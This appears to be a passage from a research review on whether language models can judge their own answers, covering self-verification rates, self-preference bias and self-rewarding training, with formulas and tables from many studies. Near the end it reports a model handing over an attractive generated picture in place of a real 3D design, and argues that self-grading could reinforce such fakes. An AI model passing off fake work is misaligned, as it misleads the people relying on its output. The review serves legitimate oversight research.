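This is about the most favourable evidence for self-grading, but the researchers supplied the false scores. In training, the false answer would be one that the model itself had assigned enough probability to generate.

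## Whether a model can spot the errors in its own answers

Self-rewarding training needs a model that can tell its better answers from its worse ones. When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can test this ability without asking for scores. They have the model accept or reject each of its answers, then check its decisions against an answer key.

### Acceptance rates

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. Let a be the rate at which the model accepts its right answers, and b the rate at which it accepts its wrong ones. Of all its answers, a share pa are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. The accuracy among accepted answers is therefore:

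pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Subtracting p gives the gain from discarding the rejected answers:

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Everything in this expression except a − b is positive, so self-grading helps only if a exceeds b. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and accepts 90% of its right answers. If it also accepts 90% of its wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers stays at 60%. If it accepts 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 73%.

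The same difference, a − b, determines how useful preference pairs are. If a model grades one right and one wrong answer to a prompt, and its verdicts are independent, it passes only the right one with probability a(1 − b) and only the wrong one with probability b(1 − a). The first probability exceeds the second by a − b. With a at 90% and b at 50%, the model orders 45% of pairs correctly and 5% wrongly, and gives both answers the same verdict in the rest. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that a − b also limits how well a judge can measure progress. If a model's true accuracy rises by 10 points and a and b stay the same, the share of its answers that this judge accepts rises by only 4 points.

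For training, a and b have to describe answers to the same prompt, but studies usually pool them over many prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of its answers right on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones. It accepts 90% of its answers to easy prompts and 50% of its answers to hard ones, whether they are right or wrong. Overall, it then accepts 80% of its right answers (a) and 55% of its wrong ones (b), and accuracy among accepted answers is 69%, up from 60%. Yet the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones on any single prompt, so its grades would be useless for preference pairs.

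### Accuracy without discrimination

Many studies report how often a model's verdicts on its own answers are correct. In the same notation, that is pa + (1 − p)(1 − b). Consider three models that each accept 90% of their answers at random:

| Share of answers that are right | Share of verdicts that are correct | Accuracy among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% |
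| 90% | 82% | 90% |

Each of the three models accepts its wrong answers as often as its correct ones (a = b), so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The better writers still appear to be better at grading themselves, with a correlation of exactly 1 across the models. This is because a judge that accepts nearly everything is right whenever the answer is right, and better writers give more right answers.

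Pairwise tests on a shared pool of answers avoid this problem. Every judge sees the same pairs, so a model that writes better answers doesn't get an easier set to grade, and a judge that would approve every answer still has to pick one from each pair. The GE-consistency result is therefore not an artefact of this problem. But a shared pool contains few of the judge's own answers, so researchers who want to study those have to report a and b separately.

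### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 37 open models judge answers to nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku and logic puzzles to mathematics and factual knowledge. The main comparison covers 21 models given further training after learning to continue text. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families, reasoning step by step before marking each answer correct or incorrect.

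Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts, as the artefact predicts for verdicts on their own answers. But better solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers than weaker solvers did. They also accepted more wrong answers from their own family and slightly fewer from other families. The gain, which Lu and colleagues calculated with the formula above, was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking themselves than weaker solvers did.

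Part of the difference is arithmetic. If a model accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 13 points when 60% of the original answers are correct, but by only 4 points when 90% are. A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while answers from other families include many by weaker models. But this can't explain why a model accepts a larger share of wrong answers when they are its own.

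Reasoning training raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average and made them much more useful as judges of answers from other model families. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers than before and gained less from checking themselves. A test on other models' answers would therefore have shown judging improve along with answering, even though self-grading became less useful.

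An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (2024), found that the gain from self-verification grew with the computing power used in a model's initial training. Lu and colleagues point out that the study covered older models, and they too found larger gains in the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. If so, a model with a small gain may still be good at finding errors, because it may have corrected the ones it could find before finishing. The remaining errors would still be ones it tends to miss, so it would learn little from its own grades.

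Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Hard mistakes and a model's own mistakes

A strong model may accept its own wrong answers because stronger models' errors are harder for any judge to detect. Or it may be especially likely to accept mistakes it made itself. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these explanations by having six models judge one another's wrong answers as well as their own.

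The six were small open models that answer questions about images, tested on questions from five medical datasets. When judging their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Their balanced accuracy averaged between 52% and 60% depending on the dataset, so they accepted correct answers only 4 to 19 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Medical images may be unusually hard, since in a smaller comparison of five models, acceptance of wrong answers was 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images.

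For the main test, each model judged 20,394 wrong answers written by all six, without being told who wrote them. Jin and colleagues then fitted a regression for the log-odds of accepting a wrong answer:

log-odds of acceptance = judge + writer + dataset + extra for the judge's own answers + question effects

The judge term accounts for some models accepting more answers overall, and the writer term accounts for some models making mistakes that are more convincing to all judges. The remaining term measures how much more readily a judge accepts a wrong answer it wrote itself. It was positive for all six models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepted another model's wrong answers 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 would raise this to 78% for its own wrong answers.

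This could still be a general preference among the judges for their own answers, which would raise both a and b and leave discrimination unchanged. Jin and colleagues therefore ran a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last two columns show, after adjustment, how many percentage points more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Judge | Odds ratio for its own wrong answers (first test) | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own right answers |
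|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore about 7 points narrower for their own answers, with a 95% interval from 2 to 12. Much of this difference comes from Gemma 4, and without it the average would be about 3 points. The estimates for Phi-4 and MedGemma go the other way, though both are too uncertain to establish a direction. So the evidence is strong that these models favour their own mistakes, but weaker that they are worse at telling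 right answers from wrong ones when the answers are their own.

A likely reason is that the judge repeats the reasoning that produced the mistake. When the models answered a question again without seeing their first, wrong answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the mistake 79% of the time. Accepting the first answer whenever the second agreed with it let through 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. The extreme case is the perfectly coupled judge in the previous section, which passes everything it writes.

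Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the model a narrower task. Their procedure finds a visual detail on which the original answer and a rival answer disagree. The model looks for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, then picks the answer that its observation supports. On average across the datasets, the gap between a and b roughly doubled, from 11 to 22 points. The judge was the same model throughout, so how well it tells right answers from wrong ones depends partly on how it checks them.

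### Picking the best of several answers

These acceptance rates are pooled over questions, so they don't directly show whether a model can rank several answers to one prompt. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested this on 86 problems from a mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9%.

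That is still better than picking at random. According to Jain, the model recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies that a single solution was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Both models could therefore tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, but they missed more than half of the possible improvement.

The model that solved more problems also had the larger gap between finding a right answer and choosing it, but two models are too few to show a general trend. On the 86 problems, a stronger judge from another family improved selection by 3.5 percentage points (three problems), and a weaker one made it worse by 2.3 points (two problems), so both differences are small.

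How a model is asked to judge its own answers also affects how well it judges them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models write as many as 16 solutions to programming and mathematics problems. When a model chose a solution by comparing them in pairs, accuracy was up to 10% higher than when it scored each separately from 1 to 10. Singh and colleagues explain that a model scoring one solution at a time has no fixed scale and often gives high marks to plausible mistakes. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding procedure scores each answer separately, so it may not make full use of the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

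### Frontier models and their own proofs

Final answers are easy to mark, but a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts, most with advanced degrees, marked all 1,860 steps and found 58% correct. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, insufficiently justified or built on an earlier mistake.

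GPT-5 was the best of 29 judges, with a balanced accuracy of 87% on single steps. For some of the others, the two published averages allow a calculation of a and b:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (a) | Wrong steps accepted (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

The weaker judges fail mainly by accepting mistakes. These rates cover all three writers' proofs, but Pandit and colleagues also compared how the three models judged their own proofs and one another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other two models'. But GPT-5 caught its smallest share in Gemini's proofs too, so Gemini's mistakes were probably hard for any judge to find, and this result alone doesn't show that Gemini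 misses errors because they are its own.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, on all but a few problems, models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving, but it is weak evidence because a judge can beat a low score by guessing. If a model gets 30% of the steps in a proof right, a judge that tosses a coin for each step will be right about 50% of the time, and a judge that accepts every step will match the model's 30%. The acceptance rates are better evidence, and they show that the strongest models can tell correct steps from incorrect ones on difficult work.

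Other research on proofs has found similar results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader built on OpenAI's o3 misgraded 28.9% of o3's own proofs, compared with at most 23.3% of other models' proofs. According to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), most leading models now give marks close to those of human graders, but even the strongest seldom match them exactly.

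Repeated revision can make it harder for a model to spot its own errors. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes using one model to write proofs, grade them, and revise them in response to the grading. The grader judged some incorrect final proofs to be correct. The paper suggests that revision had removed only the flaws the grader could detect.

### Self-correction

A model that can spot its mistakes should also be able to improve an answer by reviewing it, but early results were discouraging. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) found that self-critique often made results worse on formal reasoning and planning problems, while a reliable external checker improved them considerably.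 Kamoi and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that studies often overstated self-correction because they used unrealistic set-ups or unfair comparisons.

Newer results are more favourable. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them answer and then revise with no outside help. Pooled over the models, accuracy or game scores improved on every benchmark. But higher accuracy doesn't show that a model recognised its mistakes, because a revision is also a second attempt. For two benchmarks, the published counts show separately what happened to right and wrong first answers. In one, the model must give true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. The other consists of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

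| Model | Logic: right answers spoiled | Logic: wrong answers fixed | Exam: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for logic, 2.5 for the exam) | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

On the logic problems, the models nearly always kept their right answers and fixed at least half of their wrong ones, so they could clearly tell right answers from wrong ones. On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because there were so many more wrong answers to fix. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11% to 13.5%, although it kept only about a quarter of its right answers. The exam percentages for right answers are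 based on few cases, but the contrast with the logic problems is large. Stav and colleagues also found that revision helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify.

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked, but most of these checks change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier reasoning. In *First Try Matters* (2025), the share of reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. These figures make self-checking look worse than it is, because a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to correct. If 95% of first answers are right, even a perfect check can correct only the other 5%.

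*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that after a wrong answer, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often start again without working out why the first attempt failed, and that their checks largely repeat the earlier reasoning. Training can probably improve these checks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

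### A fresh context or a second model

A model may also miss a mistake because of where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same error either in their own output or in someone else's text, and they often corrected it only in the other person's text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5% across 14 open models, which fell by 89.3% when the word "Wait" was added after the error. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. In self-rewarding training, the judge reads a finished answer in a new prompt, which should avoid much of this problem, but a new prompt can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

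*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the same model in the same conversation, by the same model in a new conversation, and by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in total, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were added to each. Reviewers listed the errors they found, and their lists were scored by F1. The best cross-model condition, a review by GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%. Claude scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one. Claude's score in a new conversation did not differ significantly from either of the other two scores.

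With only 30 pieces of work, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and Song did not test whether the conditions were equivalent. Some results suggest that a second model helps. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

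Claude also planted the errors on purpose, according to the study's logs, so they did not come from its own false beliefs. A study of planted errors can show whether a model reviews its own text less carefully, but it largely leaves out cases where the same gap in knowledge leads the model both to make a mistake and to approve it.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, studied mistakes that models had made naturally. They measured how improbable an answer was according to a second model, and compared this with the first model's own uncertainty. On a general-knowledge test, the second model's signal ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's. The second model didn't need to be stronger than the first, although the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide on some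 trivia questions. The models were small, and neither signal is a written grade. Both percentages also come from comparing answers to different questions, so even the 59% may partly reflect which questions were hard.

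## Whether a model favours its own writing

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own news summaries, and that this ability correlated with preferring them. This suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it. Much of the later research is about how far a simpler explanation accounts for the preference.

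### Three reasons to choose one's own answer

A model shows self-preference when it chooses its own answer over another model's because it wrote that answer, or because the answer reads like something it would write. A model can also choose its own answer without self-preference, either because the answer is better or because the model can't tell which is better and happens to guess its own.

The first reason seems to explain a lot. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, the 2025 paper that also reported the cross-model pattern, looked at tasks with checkable answers. According to Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the 2025 paper found that when strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right.

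An obvious correction is to subtract the oracle's verdicts from the judge's. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Let v be how often it votes for itself in those cases, and u how often it votes for itself when its answer is the worse one. Then:

share of votes for itself − w = (1 − w)u − w(1 − v)

The first term on the right is undeserved credit and the second is unrecognised merit, and the two can cancel. If a model's answer is better 80% of the time and it votes for itself at random 80% of the time, u and v are both 80%. The difference is then 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0, so the judge looks unbiased even though its votes contain no information about which answer is better.

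Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore focus on u. But u is also high when a judge is unsure, and a model is often unsure on the questions it got wrong. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and it would vote for anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

Their baseline separates the two. They take a question that the judge answered incorrectly and for which the reference answer was right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and repeat the measurement. Self-preference is the first probability minus the second. The table shows both stages for multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH500).

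| Judge | MATH500, votes for own wrong answer | MATH500, after baseline | MMLU, votes for own wrong answer | MMLU, after baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.1% | −1.5 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | 1.4 | 43.2% | 0.9 |
| Average of all 11 judges | 39.4% | 2.0 | 49.1% | 6.9 |

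The baseline removes most of the apparent bias on both tests. On MMLU it removes at least 64% for every judge, but seven of the 11 still show a statistically significant bias, compared with two of 11 on MATH500. Sample size explains part of that difference, since some of the MATH500 figures are based on only 20 to 30 wrong answers. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure.

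They also reran the experiment on news summaries, with GPT-5 as the oracle. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries 47% to 50% of the time, and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. The first rate alone looks like strong self-preference, but the comparison suggests that the original finding may even have had the direction of the bias wrong for those two models.

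A weakness of the baseline is that another model's wrong answer may be less convincing than the judge's own, in which case any judge would vote for it less often. Roytburg and colleagues tried limiting the replacements to those that gave the same wrong answer and, separately, to those from models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent but noisier. The regression on medical images accounted for this weakness with a separate term for each writer, and still showed that models favoured their own mistakes.

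### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 instructions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, judging each pair once in each order.

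The first column below shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. A judge that mostly picks whichever answer comes first will score low on this measure, so Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline. The baseline is how often the same judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference |
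|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured the others, and three were close to zero. The average is +1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 14. Very few of the models are as nearly impartial as this average suggests, so it is a poor guide to any one model. The same was true of the average for correlations within single people in the psychology studies.

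Seven of the 20 models were poor judges. When one answer was better by at least 2.5 points, they picked it less than 80% of the time, and four of them did little better than guessing. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than eight points, four favoured other models by more than eight, and three fell in between.

Capability didn't predict which group a model would fall into. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that stronger models often show more self-preference, but they found no clear linear relation between self-preference and the quality of a model's answers. Their published figures also give a correlation of only 0.17 between self-preference and success at picking the much better answer, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.6.

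Within the Qwen2.5 family, however, the bias left after the baseline rises steadily with model size. In the MMLU results of Roytburg and colleagues, it increases from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 at 72 billion. This may only mean that larger models' mistakes are more persuasive than the replacements. Either way, we can't assume that a model that writes well will judge its own writing fairly.

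The sign of a model's self-preference can also change with the task. Llama 3.3 70B had a self-preference of −15 points in the study of equal answers and −4 on MATH500, but +23 on MMLU.

The equal-quality method has two limitations. First, GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so many "equal" pairs are probably slightly unequal. Second, the baseline corrects for position better than for general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. A model that writes long answers and favours them regardless of author will choose its own more often than the baseline predicts, because the baseline averages over pairs in which the designated answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter.

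### Eight doctors marking each other

The largest effects in recent models come from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. All eight models ranked the same answer, so its quality can't account for the difference.

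| Judge | Places higher than outside judges put the same answer | Score compared with outside judges (0 to 5 scale) | Share of rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This gap slightly overstates how far judges raise their own answers, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If each judge raises its own answer by d places, the measured gap is d + d/7, so a gap of 1.22 corresponds to a d of about 1.07.

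The columns differ because they measure different things. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly every rival, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so most of its preference for its own answers was warranted. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them far higher, presumably because it scores all models harshly but itself less harshly. The ranks matter more than the scores for training on preferences.

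The study shows that models judge their own answers more favourably than outside judges do, but not how much of the disagreement is error, because physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

Models showed no detectable preference for their own writing when software decided what counted as an improvement. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as a ban on commas, and one edit per draft that a program had confirmed would fix the fault. The model that wrote the draft rejected the fix 15.3% of the time, while a different model seeing the draft for the first time rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, which includes zero.

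This null result covers four mid-tier models and simple instructions. The outside judges also varied in strictness, rejecting between 9% and 44% of fixes depending on whose drafts they saw. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Still, the result fits the idea that self-preference appears only when grading is partly a matter of taste, since checking whether a text obeys a ban on commas requires none.

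### A taste that models share

A preference for one's own text can also be part of a wider preference for text by any model. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the descriptions, so the results form a grid of writers and choosers, with each model's verdicts on its own text along the diagonal. The analysis fits this equation to the share of choices that went to the model's text:

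share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ if the writer and the chooser are the same model

The extra term γ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so a larger one is unlikely for these models, all from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares running a company with an interest in the answer, but the data come from other researchers.

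All five models chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over those written by a person 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

A comparison with outside models can't detect a bias that those models share. If all eight judges in the medical study overrated an answer by the same amount, the comparison would show no self-preference. A low self-preference score therefore doesn't mean that a model judges its own writing well.

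### When every answer is the model's own

All of these experiments set a model's answers against someone else's, whereas self-rewarding training usually compares only the model's own answers to one prompt. Suppose the score that a model gives an answer has four parts:

score = quality + own-text bonus + other features the judge responds to + noise

Like any constant added to every score for a prompt, the bonus cancels if it is the same for everything the model writes. With q for quality and t for the other features, that leaves:

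score₁ − score₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (t₁ − t₂) + noise

Suppose the model in training writes answers X and Y, with true qualities of 4 and 3, and another model writes answer Z, with a true quality of 4.5.

| Bias | X (own) | Y (own) | Z (other model's) | Best of all three | Best of its own two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | Z | X |
| One point extra for every answer of its own | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | X | X |
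| 0.75 less for X, 0.75 more for Y | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.5 | Z | Y |

The judge in the second row would fail a test of self-preference, because it ranks X above a better answer by another model. It would still work well for training, since it ranks X above Y. The judge in the third row would pass the test, because it correctly chooses Z and its bonus for its own text averages zero, but it reinforces the worse of its own two answers.

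So a high self-preference score doesn't by itself disqualify a model from grading its own work, and a low one doesn't qualify it.

The bonus does not always cancel out. On a five-point scale, a bonus of one point would give answers worth 4.2 and 4.8 the same maximum score, so the model could no longer separate them. If training keeps every answer above a fixed score, the bonus lets weak answers through. It also puts the model's weaker answers ahead of better ones when training mixes in answers by people or other models.

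### Familiarity and length

The harm comes from t, the features other than quality that raise one of a model's answers above another. Familiarity is the most worrying candidate. Researchers measure it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of a text, the perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives each piece of the text a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each piece one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do. Żatuchin describes this result as holding regardless of who wrote the text. A model's own text is usually predictable to that model, so the model would favour it even without recognising it as its own.

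Two other results support this. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference on the same questions fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so it doesn't seem to depend on knowing the author. According to Żatuchin, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both answers in a single style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

If judges also favour the more familiar of their own answers, the bonus won't cancel, because a model's samples differ in how probable they are. A model that has absorbed the mistake about the sky reflecting the sea may give that answer a higher probability than the correct one about scattered light. It would then score the mistake higher and make it more probable still. The bonus does damage when a model is confidently wrong in this way, but a model that has learned the right answer will usually also give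 it the highest probability, and the bonus will then favour it.

This part of the case relies more on argument than on measurement, because the perplexity result doesn't isolate differences among one model's answers to the same prompt. Researchers could test it directly and fairly simply by adding perplexity and length to the regression that compares one checkpoint's answers to the same prompt, then checking whether either predicts the model's score when the oracle's rating is held fixed.

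In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a score 0.59 points higher, after controlling for the question, the judge, the writer and the order of presentation. If none of that gain reflected quality, a model grading its own work would prefer an answer over one that was half as long and half a point better. Some of the gain probably did reflect quality, because a longer medical answer can cover more, and completeness was one of the five criteria. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, so again the study didn't compare one model's answers to the same prompt.

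Judging answers on separate criteria may reduce such effects. Yang and colleagues had four strongly self-preferring models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first sometimes raised self-preference slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

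### Professional work

Most of these studies use short answers, but judges can also go wrong on longer professional work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe grading the results by the standards that apply to employees. The best models met 65% of those standards. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer had made a simple, clean chart.

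In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

Suppose a model preferred its own cluttered chart to a designer's clean one. If it raised the scores of all its own work equally, or of anything made by a model, the bias would cancel in training. But if it preferred the chart because it contained more information, it might also prefer the more cluttered of two drafts of its own.

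The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human graders on freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture and video. The researchers built an automated judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. They set its threshold using four earlier models, so that it passed about 3% of their projects, in line with human graders. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

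The report doesn't name the model behind the judge, so this is evidence that automated judges can overrate AI work, but not that they favour their own. The judge also ranked the models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.90, so this is another case where a high correlation across models accompanies poor verdicts on single pieces of work.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that checking such work takes the same skill with professional software that the models lack when they produce it. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. If GPT-5.5 graded two of its own attempts from the pictures alone, one with a plain rendering of the real 3D model and one with a fake, the fake would probably win and training would reinforce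 it, even if GPT-5.5 had no preference for its own work.

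## What happens when a model trains on its own grades

A judge that prefers the fake bathroom picture does limited damage in one round of training. Over many rounds, the damage depends on whether the model learns to catch the fake as its own work improves (joint improvement).

### Two self-graded updates to Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues measured how well the model wrote and judged answers as training went on. To test writing, they had GPT-4 compare the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. To test judging, they counted how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people had. They call the initial fine-tuning the first of three rounds, so only two rounds involve self-grading.

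| Training so far | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% |
| Round 1: judging examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Round 2: first self-graded update | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Round 3: second self-graded update | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The writing clearly improved. In direct comparisons, the round 2 model beat the round 1 model 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and the round 3 model beat the round 2 model 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The researchers also found improvement in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. Part of the gain may reflect a preference for longer answers, since the average length more than doubled between rounds 1 and 3. Mathematics and reasoning improved little.

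The evidence on judging is weaker because 13.6 points of the 16.6-point rise in agreement with people came from training on judging examples, before the model had graded anything for training. That step also showed that a model can become a much better judge without becoming a better writer, since the models with and without judging examples each won about 31% of their direct comparisons.

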